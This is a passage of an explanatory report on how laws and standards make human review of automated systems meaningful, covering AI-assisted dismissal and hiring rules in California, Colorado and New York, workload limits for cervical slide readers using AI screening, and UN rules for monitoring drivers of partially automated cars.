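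Of the three, only California clearly requires a person to examine this worker's case before the dismissal. Under the act, either checking the scan records or talking to the supervisor can count as corroboration. But the scan records show the same missing items as the chart, so the faulty scanner's data would seem to confirm the recommendation. Talking to the supervisor would probably reveal both problems.

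A made-up example shows how much the choice of evidence matters. Suppose faulty scanners make 10% of the system's recommendations wrong. The scan records match every recommendation, so 10% of the recommendations they corroborate are still wrong. If supervisors instead confirm 90% of the correct recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 recommendations they confirm 810 correct ones and 30 wrong ones, and about 3.6% of those confirmed are wrong. They also fail to confirm 90 correct recommendations, which the employer would have to drop or support with other evidence. A legislature that wanted independent evidence could have excluded the system's own data, as the earlier version of SB 947 came closer to doing.

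A quota can also be unlawful even when other evidence confirms that the worker missed it. According to a California Senate analysis, existing state law protects workers from punishment for missing a quota that leaves no time to use the bathroom or follow safety rules. SB 947 forbids employers from using automated systems to break labour law. The manager should therefore check how the warehouse set the quota as well as whether the worker missed it.

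None of the laws sets a minimum review time. Colorado sets a 45-day deadline, which can only push reviewers to work faster. The August proposal would require time stamps, so an inspector could question whether a reviewer who decided 60 cases in an hour had read the evidence. It would also require a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer", which may include evidence the reviewer didn't read.

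Colorado requires written reasons specific to the evidence, which are more useful to an inspector because a reviewer who never heard of the scanner fault cannot easily explain why it didn't matter. But software could weaken this test. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October revision barred automated decision tools from performing the review but allowed software that only summarises information or drafts text. A reviewer could then sign reasons drafted by a language model, and the inspector would need to question the reviewer to find out whether the reasoning was their own.

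### When the tool counts for too little

The American duties depend on how much influence a tool had on the decision, and the employer is the first to judge that. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is an earlier rule of this kind. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates, but only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

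An employer can therefore avoid the law's requirements by giving the tool's score the same weight as an interview. Nobody outside the company can easily check the weights, and a manager who claims to treat the score as one factor among many may still follow it almost every time.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, a result they called "null compliance". An employer might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Nearly all the published audits reported selection rates above a common threshold for suspecting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers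 with worse results may have decided the law didn't cover them.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a later audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, examined the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in roughly two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they haven't been told about, so an enforcement system that relies on complaints will miss employers who wrongly decide that they are exempt.

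The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two tests of whether a tool materially influences a decision. The first would exempt a tool only if its effect on the decision was trivial. The second could exempt it if other information played a much larger part. Both would presume influence when a decision-maker saw a score or recommendation and the decision matched it. Under the first test, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the manager had recorded a judgement before seeing the output.

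The October draft kept a presumption that the tool influenced the decision. In an example from National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even if the manager interviewed everyone and read their files. A company can't avoid it just by giving the score less weight, as it could under New York's test. The presumption will also apply to some managers who would have made the same choice without the score, but they can prove this by writing down their view before seeing the score.

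California's act does not define "primarily", so an employer might argue that the warehouse manager relied mainly on the personnel file and that the recommendation only prompted the manager to look at it. If so, the manager has already done most of what corroboration requires, and the employer avoids little except the duties to notify the worker and describe the data. But if the claim is false, the worker gets no notice and may never learn that software was involved. The act partly addresses this by putting the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that it used an automated system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". An employer's lawyers may try to exploit the absence of dismissal from that phrase, although the same sentence mentions it later. Even if they fail, someone must first discover that the employer used the system.

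### Employers' objections and the unions' case

Business groups object that these laws are costly and hard to interpret. In Colorado, companies had about six weeks between the final rules and the start of the act. AFSA (2026), a trade association of consumer lenders, argued that companies cannot responsibly set up a review function in weeks, because they need qualified reviewers, training, access to evidence and a way to document each case. It asked for nine to twelve months. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, says that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise does not bind future decisions and that the state gave no examples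 of such violations.

These objections are strong on timing, because a company that has to appoint reviewers in a hurry will probably appoint whoever is free, which makes rubber-stamping likely. They are weaker as an argument against review itself. Suppose the warehouse company's software recommends 400 dismissals a year, and a manager spends two hours reviewing each at $50 an hour. The reviews would cost $40,000 a year. That is $100 per case, probably less than the cost of hiring and training a replacement for one good worker. Lenders that refuse thousands of applications a week would pay much more, and Colorado limits its requirement to what is commercially reasonable partly for their sake.

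California's civil penalty is $500 per violation. On the same figures, an employer would save $100 each time it skipped the review, so the penalty alone would make skipping unprofitable only if the state caught more than one violation in five. The act also allows punitive damages and attorney's fees, which could deter employers more. But only the labour commissioner and public prosecutors are clearly authorised to enforce it. The February version would have let workers sue, as Crowell & Moring describe. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties in Article 26.

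Employers also disagree with the rule-makers about what counts as human judgement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked Colorado to consider whether a person has "the practical ability and authority" to override a tool, not how often the person does so. The Chamber is right that frequent agreement with an accurate tool proves nothing. But an employer could satisfy this test with a job description and a training certificate, and Poland's advisers also had authority on paper. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, argued that using software to pick out accounts or applications for human review should not count as influencing the decision. This is reasonable if every case eventually gets a proper review. If people examine only the cases the software selects, the rest get no human review, which is how low-scoring applicants lost their chance in the ICO's recruitment study.

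The labour movement wants rules that define the reviewer's tasks and powers more precisely. *SB 947* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) names the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's source. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts American human-review bills into four groups. The weakest require only some human involvement, and some of these exempt a company from disclosing its use of AI once a person has reviewed the output. Khan warns that even a cursory review can then become an "escape clause". Other bills give workers the right to reject or modify an output, require evidence beyond the output, or reserve particular tasks for people. An Illinois bill, for instance, would bar AI from tasks including nursing assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge patients.

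Inspectors can check a named task more easily than "meaningful" involvement. For example, they can ask whether a nurse carried out the assessment or whether the warehouse manager spoke to the supervisor. But a company may do only the listed tasks, so anything the list omits may go undone. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs as well as improving decisions, so a task may be reserved for people even if they don't do it better. Where software is more accurate, reserving the task for people could lead to worse decisions for patients or applicants.

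Khan also considers the reviewer, who is usually an employee too. The warehouse manager may have a target for closing cases and may take the blame if a dismissal is wrong. One California bill would protect health workers from liability for harm caused by an AI system. An earlier version of another bill would have barred companies from using performance targets that push workers to accept a system's recommendations. Such a ban would directly address the pressure alleged at naviHealth, which a longer list of reviewing tasks would not remove.

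Khan sees union contracts as templates for more detailed rules, because they can take account of how people and machines work together in a particular workplace. SB 947's provisions do not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives them, sets out wages and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A warehouse union could use this exemption to bargain for an interview with the supervisor before every dismissal or a minimum time for each review. But a weak union might give up the statutory review for a vaguer promise.

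## Limits on how many cervical slides one person may read in a day

Unlike those three laws, the federal rules for American laboratories cap workload. Since the 1990s, they have limited how many cervical smears a person may read in a day. The limit originally applied to people searching slides under a microscope without software. It became a limit on reviewing automated output once machines began choosing which cells the reader sees first.

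### The 1988 law and the number 100

In a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A trained technician, called a cytotechnologist, searches the slide for cancer and changes that could lead to it. A slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, so a few abnormal ones are easy to miss. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites an analysis in which 79% of missed smears had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 11% of smears that readers correctly flagged.

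In November 1987 The Wall Street Journal exposed "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that gave their readers an incentive to rush. According to Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, some readers at the time were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA. The current regulation, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, combines several requirements:

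- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory, and reaching 100 must take at least an eight-hour workday.
- Someone who reads for less than eight hours gets a proportionate limit, which is the number of hours times 100, divided by 8. Four hours allow 50 slides.
- A supervisor sets a personal limit for each reader, based on that reader's accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months.
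- Before reporting results, the laboratory rechecks at least 10% of the cervical cases that readers called negative. It picks some at random and includes patients at higher risk.
- The laboratory records how many slides each person examined and how many hours that took.

A supervisor must also confirm every cervical slide that a reader calls abnormal. Most slides called negative are not checked again, so whether a cancer is missed usually depends on the first reader's attention.

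The limit works out to an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, so a reader may spend two minutes on an easy slide and ten on a difficult one. The regulation also forbids laboratories from using the limit as a performance target, since a manager could otherwise turn the maximum of 100 slides into a daily quota.

The number has little science behind it. Alberto Gutierrez of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told a federal advisory committee that it came from expert consensus. His slides, *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), also describe a government study that timed 102 readers. Their median time for a full reading under the microscope was close to what the limit implies. This is some evidence that the limit is workable, but people who work under a cap of 100 slides a day may have settled into the pace it allows, and the timings do not show how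 long a reader needs to find abnormal cells.

Other places set lower limits. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. California also set its limit at 80.

### What counts as one slide

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and selects 22 fields of view for the reader to examine. If all 22 look normal, the reader can call the slide negative without searching the rest. If any looks suspicious, the reader must examine the whole slide, which laboratories call a full manual review. A rival machine, the FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008 and shows ten fields.

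The FDA let people using the first machine read up to 200 slides a day. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) points out that the productivity figures behind this limit were partly extrapolated. The fastest of the eight readers in the trial supposedly averaged 230 slides per eight-hour day, but had worked only 4.5 hours a day and so read about 129. Nobody had shown that this person could keep up the pace for eight hours.

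The approval also didn't specify how to count a slide that needed both kinds of reading. The FDA settled this in July 2010 with a formula that keeps the total at 100 but weights the two kinds of reading differently.

| What the reader examines | Counts as | Average time implied | Most in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes | 200 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes | 100 |
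| Machine-selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes | 66 |

A reader who examines a quarter of slides in full can therefore read about 133 a day, while one who examines only 3% in full can read about 189. The formula sensibly allows extra time for suspicious slides, but it also gives a reader under pressure to finish more slides a reason to find fewer of them suspicious. Suppose a reader has reached a count of 99 and sees an odd-looking cell on the next slide. Calling the slide normal would bring the count to 99.5, while reviewing it in full would bring the count to 100.5, over the limit.

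Gutierrez later proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones, which software would update from each reader's work over the previous two to four weeks. If the updates followed reading speed, as the proposal suggests, someone who rushed for a month would get a higher limit. He suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from the timing study, which would cap the increase.

### Three readers who sped up

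Elsheikh and colleagues tested what happens when the same people read faster. Three cytotechnologists at an Indianapolis laboratory read 9,667 slides over eight weeks using the ThinPrep machine. For the first three weeks they worked at their usual speed, for the next three they went as fast as they felt was safe, and for the last two they tried to go about 15% faster still. Coworkers reread every slide.

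| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False negatives found on rereading | 11 (3.8%) | 21 (7.0%) |

The last row is the most direct evidence that faster reading reduced accuracy, but it rests on only 32 missed slides. If speed made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Elsheikh and colleagues also report a much stronger result, with a probability below 1%. They got it by tripling the number of misses, because rereading finds only about 30% of them. The true number was probably higher than 32, but multiplying the known misses by three adds no new observations, so the 8% figure is more reliable.

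The fall in abnormal findings looks more convincing, but the published counts are inconsistent. The three readers' individual totals for the fastest phase add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%. The combined results list 300, or 9.7%, and a fall from 10.4% to 9.7% could easily be chance.

The readers' comments afterwards make the effect more believable. Although the researchers had set no quota, all three readers set one for themselves, and two used timers to keep pace. They stopped glancing outside the machine's fields and ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and said they could not work this way routinely.

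The study also involved only three people, who knew that colleagues would recheck everything and may have taken less care as a result. The fastest phase came last, so the effects of speed are hard to separate from those of several weeks of accumulated strain.

Even so, the fastest phase was probably legal. Under the FDA's formula, 118.5 slides, with a fifth examined in full, count as about 83. The limit for the 6.7 hours a day the readers spent on them is about 84.

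If the difference in misses is real, slower reading prevented them with fairly little extra work. It added about 22 hours per 1,000 slides and avoided about three known misses, or nearly eight hours for each. If rereading finds only 30% of misses, the true figure was between two and three hours each. Many of these would have been mild abnormalities that might never have harmed the patient, but some were high-grade changes, which are more likely to become cancer.

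### A lower cap and a minimum of full reviews

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology, a professional body, recommended stricter limits for slides read with these machines, and most of the other major societies in the field endorsed them. Elsheikh (2015) explains three of the six recommendations:

1. Nobody should spend more than seven hours a day reading Pap tests.
2. A laboratory's readers should average no more than 70 slides a day, using the FDA's weights.
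3. Readers should examine at least 15% of machine-scanned slides in full, or twice the share that turn out abnormal, whichever is greater.

A cap of seventy slides in seven hours allows six minutes per counted slide instead of 4.8. At their usual speed, the Indianapolis readers would have stayed within this cap, with slides that counted as about 66 a day, but they would have exceeded it in the fastest phase.

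The minimum share of full reviews is useful because it weakens the incentive to treat odd cells as normal. It also makes readers look beyond the fields the machine selected, which extra time on those fields cannot do. But the minimum is tied to the recorded abnormality rate, so if every reader in a laboratory starts missing abnormal slides, both fall. At the rates reported from Indianapolis, the minimum would have dropped from about 21% to 17%, and the hurried readers, who fully reviewed 20% of their slides, would have passed.

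Elsheikh supports the cap with a second study, which used the FocalPoint machine and found the same pattern in three more readers. He co-authored that study too, so it is not fully independent. He also cites a review of earlier research, in which the ThinPrep machine helped people find more high-grade changes at 60 to 103 slides a day but not at higher workloads.

The measured benefit of using a machine also depends on how much time the unassisted readers had. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* reanalysed three large trials. Overall, readers using a machine found slightly more abnormal slides than readers without one, at a ratio of 1.07. When the comparison included only unassisted readers who had at least six minutes per slide and read no more than 50 a day, the ratio fell to 0.81. Laboratories that allow six minutes may be better in other ways, so time may not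 explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to check how much time people had before concluding that a machine outperforms them.

Gary Gill, a consultant and former cytotechnologist, told the advisory committee that almost any lower limit would help but would not be enough by itself. In *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012), he points out that most slides are normal, so readers who call them negative are usually right, even if they read carelessly. The recheck is supposed to expose such readers, but a careless recheck misses their errors and makes the first reading look better. Suppose two laboratories each receive 100 abnormal slides. The first finds 90, and its recheck finds five of the ten it missed. The second finds 70, and its recheck finds about four of the 30 it missed. Both would report a false-negative rate of roughly 5%.

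The same problem affects the personal limits that supervisors must set. A reader might examine 10,000 slides in six months and miss 80 of the 800 abnormal ones. A 10% recheck would include about eight of the missed slides, and a rechecker who caught half of those would find four. If the reader had missed twice as many, the rechecker would find about eight. A supervisor could easily attribute that difference to chance. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton he estimated that 95% to 99% of readers have the maximum as their personal limit, and the difficulty of telling readers apart may be one reason why.

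### Half a slide for a gallery chosen by AI

Hologic's newer Genius Digital Diagnostics System, cleared in 2024, lets the reader review slides on a screen instead of under a microscope. It scans the whole slide, and a neural network picks out the cells that look most relevant. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a gallery of five rows of six images, with six more per row on request. The reader must look through the entire gallery because the images are not ranked, and can also zoom in on any other part of the slide. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the reader should examine the glass slide under a microscope.

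Each case counts as half a slide toward the limit of 100, so one person may review 200 cases in eight hours, or one every 2.4 minutes. A case that also needs review under a microscope counts as 1.5 slides. Laboratories must count cases this way because the federal regulation makes the manufacturer's instructions binding.

Hologic tested its Genius Cervical AI system on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. Three pairs of readers at each laboratory, each pair a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, examined its slides with and without the AI. Hologic's instructions for users, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), reports that the pairs caught 91.7% of abnormal slides with the AI and 90.1% under an ordinary microscope, a difference that could be chance. The improvement was clearer for high-grade changes and cancer, where the catch rate rose from 74.0%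 to 81.5%. But false alarms also increased, with the pairs wrongly placing 5.2% of less serious or normal slides in that category, up from 2.8%.

Hologic also timed the 12 cytotechnologists, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. Eleven of the medians were below the 144 seconds that the limit implies. The fastest reader caught 92.3% of abnormal slides, about the same share as the typical reader. Across the group, reading time accounted for 0.3% of the variation in the catch rate (r² = 0.003). Hologic concluded that review time had not affected performance, and the FDA repeated that conclusion in its decision.

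Hologic can fairly call its limit cautious compared with its readers' pace. At the middle of their median times, about 101 seconds per case, a person could review 285 cases in eight hours. A later study by Murphy also found short review times, 70.1 seconds per case compared with 138.0 on the older ThinPrep machine. Agreement with the laboratory's original diagnosis was similar on both machines. That diagnosis may have been wrong, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than Hologic's comparison with a panel of experts.

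### Why 12 readers can't show what rushing does

The readers in Hologic's study chose their own speed, so comparing them doesn't show what would happen if they had to read faster. A quick reader may be more experienced, while a slow one may need the extra time to do equally well. Suppose an expert takes 50 seconds per case and a newcomer takes 100, and both catch 92% of abnormal slides. Comparing the two would show no link between time and accuracy, yet each might catch only 85% if a manager told them to work twice as fast.

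Readers also differ in how readily they call a slide abnormal. The slowest reader caught 98.0% of abnormal slides but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal ones. Twelve readers are too few to separate such habits from the effect of time. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation (about −0.5) to a fairly strong positive one (about 0.6).

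The conditions were also easier than ordinary work in some ways. Between 31% and 39% of the slides were abnormal, compared with about 10% in the Indianapolis laboratory. A reader who sees an abnormal slide every few minutes is less likely to lose concentration than one who sees dozens of normal slides in a row. Hologic's readers also fitted the study around other duties, so their results can't show how well anyone reads the last cases of a 200-case day.

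A better test would give the same people different amounts of time, as Elsheikh and colleagues did with the older machine. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment that also did this. In it, 19 pathologists and 37 students decided whether single blood cells were cancerous, with five seconds per image in some rounds and one second in others. Under time pressure the pathologists, like the students, decided on less evidence. Judging one cell in one second is very different from reading a gallery of 30 images, but the result makes it harder to assume that expertise protects people from the effects of hurrying. Neither study tested people using the Genius system.

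More time would not help with cells that the AI leaves out of the gallery. In a small Hologic test of 30 abnormal slides, reviewers always found at least one abnormal object among the selected images, which suggests that such omissions are uncommon. If so, most missed slides would be ones where the reader overlooked or misjudged evidence on the screen. Extra attention could prevent some of those mistakes.

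### A fast reader and the hourly limit

The daily limit of 200 cases would not restrain Hologic's fastest reader much, but the proportionate limit for shorter days would. At 46 seconds each, 200 cases take about 2.6 hours. The rule allows about 32 slides in that time, or 64 of these cases, which count as half a slide each, so the reader would read about three times the limit. The true average would be somewhat longer than 46 seconds because a few cases took two minutes or more, but the reader would still be far over the limit.

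The reader could comply by examining each case for longer, or by still spending 46 seconds on each and pausing for about 98 seconds afterward, which would spread the 200 cases over eight hours. If the laboratory counted the pauses as examination time, its records would show no violation. Breaks may help a little by keeping the reader alert, as Gill argues, but they don't add to the time spent examining each slide.

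The definition of an hour of reading therefore matters as much as the number of slides. Hologic's times cover the review of each case, while a laboratory might also include reading the patient's history and entering the result. The more time a laboratory counts for these tasks, the faster its staff can read slides without breaking the rule. Gill complained that laboratories define screening time differently, often to the patient's disadvantage.

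### New York's proposal and the inspector's calculator

New York State has a stricter limit than the federal one and is considering dropping it. The state Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (August 2026) lists proposed changes beside the current rules.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical slides in eight hours | 80 | 100 |
| Average time per slide | 6 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
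| Exception | A laboratory director may approve up to 96 for an accurate, experienced reader | None |
| Limit for seven hours of reading | 70 | 87 |

New York's current limit gives readers six minutes per slide, the same time that the professional society's cap implies. The proposal would end that. It would also remove a sensible feature of the current system, under which a reader must show good results before going above 80 slides a day and the director must notify the state. A laboratory could instead set anyone's limit at 100 from the start, although it would still have to assess each reader at least every six months, or every three months in the first year with a semi-automated device.

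The proposal counts hours more strictly than the federal rule does. To reach 100 slides, a person would have to spend eight hours examining them, whereas the federal text refers to an eight-hour workday. New York would still exclude breaks and other duties from the calculation. Few people read for eight hours, so most would have a limit below 100. Someone who read for seven hours could still examine 17 more slides a day than now. The department's draft lists the changes without giving reasons or evidence on accuracy.

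Whichever limit applies, inspectors enforce it mainly by checking records. They compare the number of slides each person examined with the hours recorded, and ask how the supervisor set that person's limit. A single limit for the whole laboratory does not satisfy the federal rule. In 2024 and 2025, inspectors still found laboratories without written procedures for recording hours or adjusting limits for shorter workdays.

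Bredt told Paxton that he brought a calculator to inspections and had never seen a laboratory catch its own violation. Staff would check that nobody had read more than 100 slides in a day but forget to adjust for the hours worked. *Informatics applied to cytology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008) describes laboratory software that stops a reader who has reached the daily limit from signing out more cases. To catch the 46-second reader, such software would also need to record when each case was opened and closed.

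When inspectors find that someone exceeded the limit, the laboratory must have every slide that person read that day examined again, and must prove this was done before it can pass the inspection. Re-examining 200 Genius cases would take another eight hours at the permitted pace. The penalty is well designed, because it takes the laboratory more time than the rushing saved and gives each affected patient a second reading. But it depends on hours recorded by the laboratory itself.

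## Driver-assistance systems that check whether the driver is attentive

In some cars, sensors check the human supervisor continuously and the car reacts within seconds, whereas a laboratory counts its own reading hours and an inspector may not see the count until months later. These cars are partially automated, meaning they steer, accelerate and brake while the driver watches the road and takes over when something goes wrong. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise work this way. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules drawn up by a United Nations commission in Geneva, keeps the driver responsible for the car at all times.

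Unlike a doctor signing off on a denial, the driver supervises a system that keeps going unless the driver intervenes, and may have only a second or two to notice and correct a mistake.

### How a car checks its driver

Older systems check attention with a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car displays a reminder. Torque is a poor guide to attention because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Newer systems add a driver-facing camera and software that estimates where the driver's eyes and head are pointing. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to monitor both hands and eyes.

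The original version of the regulation sets a deadline for each response when a driver travelling at 100 km/h looks down at a phone and doesn't look up again.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal | 140 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more forcefully, always with a sound or vibration | 220 metres |
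| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering immediately | 360 metres |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 500 metres |

A driver who lets go of the wheel gets more time. The system must make its first request within five seconds, or within ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. It must follow with a sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin stopping the car within ten more. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one of these stops, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

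The warning ends when the driver looks back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds. Under that rule alone, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, watching the road 4% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. To address this, UNECE requires carmakers to deal with repeated glances away, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer. It sets no figure for this, so how much drivers must watch the road depends partly on the carmaker and the authority that approves the car.

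Governments have since added two series of amendments, so the times may differ somewhat in newer cars. The first series dates from September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025), and allows a car to begin manoeuvres such as lane changes on motorways without asking the driver. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the car may not begin such a manoeuvre within seven seconds of telling the driver to look at the road. It must also ask drivers, usually once a month, to confirm that they have read and understood the instructions, which they can do without having read them.

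GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports the adoption of the second series. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, had criticised the draft in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car then has to judge attention mainly by where the driver is looking.

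### Why people stop noticing

People who watch for rare events get worse at detecting them, often within half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, when the air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

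A driver supervising a good system has a similar task, with long stretches in which nothing needs correcting. UNECE warns in the regulation's introduction that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. A driver who trusts the car may stop watching altogether, which safety investigators call automation complacency. This problem is in addition to the vigilance decrement seen in Mackworth's volunteers, who missed things even though they kept watching.

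In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid an operator to sit at the wheel and supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never correctly predicted her path. The operator had spent much of the journey glancing at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

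The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber's weak oversight. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the cabin camera. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this outcome well, although the operator had a real chance to prevent the death.

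Live monitoring might have helped, but Tempe's police estimated that the operator's last glance down before the crash lasted 5.3 seconds. Under the timing in Regulation 171, a warning would have come at five seconds, just before the operator looked up. Warnings earlier in the journey could have helped more, if they had persuaded the operator to put the phone away.

### Learning to answer the reminder

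The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published two studies in 2024 of how drivers behave with partial automation. In the first, a collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks, according to Electronics360. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were much more likely to check a phone or eat while Volvo's system was on than while driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they got used to the system, and others were distracted from the start. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports that they were distracted for more than 30% of the time the system was on.

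The second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Its reminders depended on the torque sensor, and the drivers triggered 3,858, about one every three miles. On average they responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. With practice they responded faster, so fewer reminders escalated. They also learned to fit other activities into the time between reminders.

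About half the reminders came while the driver had one hand on the wheel, presumably because the sensor failed to register a hand resting lightly. Drivers learn from such reminders to nudge the wheel, since holding it and watching the road did not prevent the reminder. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly said that drivers will do exactly what the system trains them to treat as paying attention.

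Drivers also get far more practice at answering reminders than at catching mistakes. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles. At the rate in the Tesla study, a driver would answer about 1,600 reminders for each mistake. People who click through approval prompts in software may also get used to answering prompts rather than catching mistakes.

Both studies were small, and neither measured crashes. The drivers chose when to switch the system on, so if they preferred quiet roads, some of the extra phone use may reflect the easier driving. The Tesla result applies most directly to systems that use torque sensors, since nudging the wheel would not work with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

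A camera measures only a signal of attention. It can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not that a driver facing the road is thinking about work. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered, and this is ETSC's main objection to relying on gaze. As with review times, gaze is better evidence of inattention than of attention. Five seconds of looking away is good evidence that a driver isn't supervising, but a driver who looks ahead for that long could still miss a cyclist.

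Seeded errors, such as the fictional weapons inserted into airport X-rays, test attention more directly, but deliberately steering a car towards a lorry to test its driver would be unsafe.

### The Autopilot recall

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pressed Tesla to strengthen its monitoring of drivers. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that NHTSA spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes and concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them a software update with additional reminders. Tesla told NHTSA that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall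 remedy* (2024) notes that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's findings.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (almost 99%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it measures only how many cars received the software. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update worked. It was concerned that owners had to opt in to the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

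PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also reports that NHTSA tested the old and new software with the driver-facing camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the update did little for cases where the driver's eyes aren't visible to the camera, but it doesn't show how the new software performed with the camera uncovered. The crash count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on.

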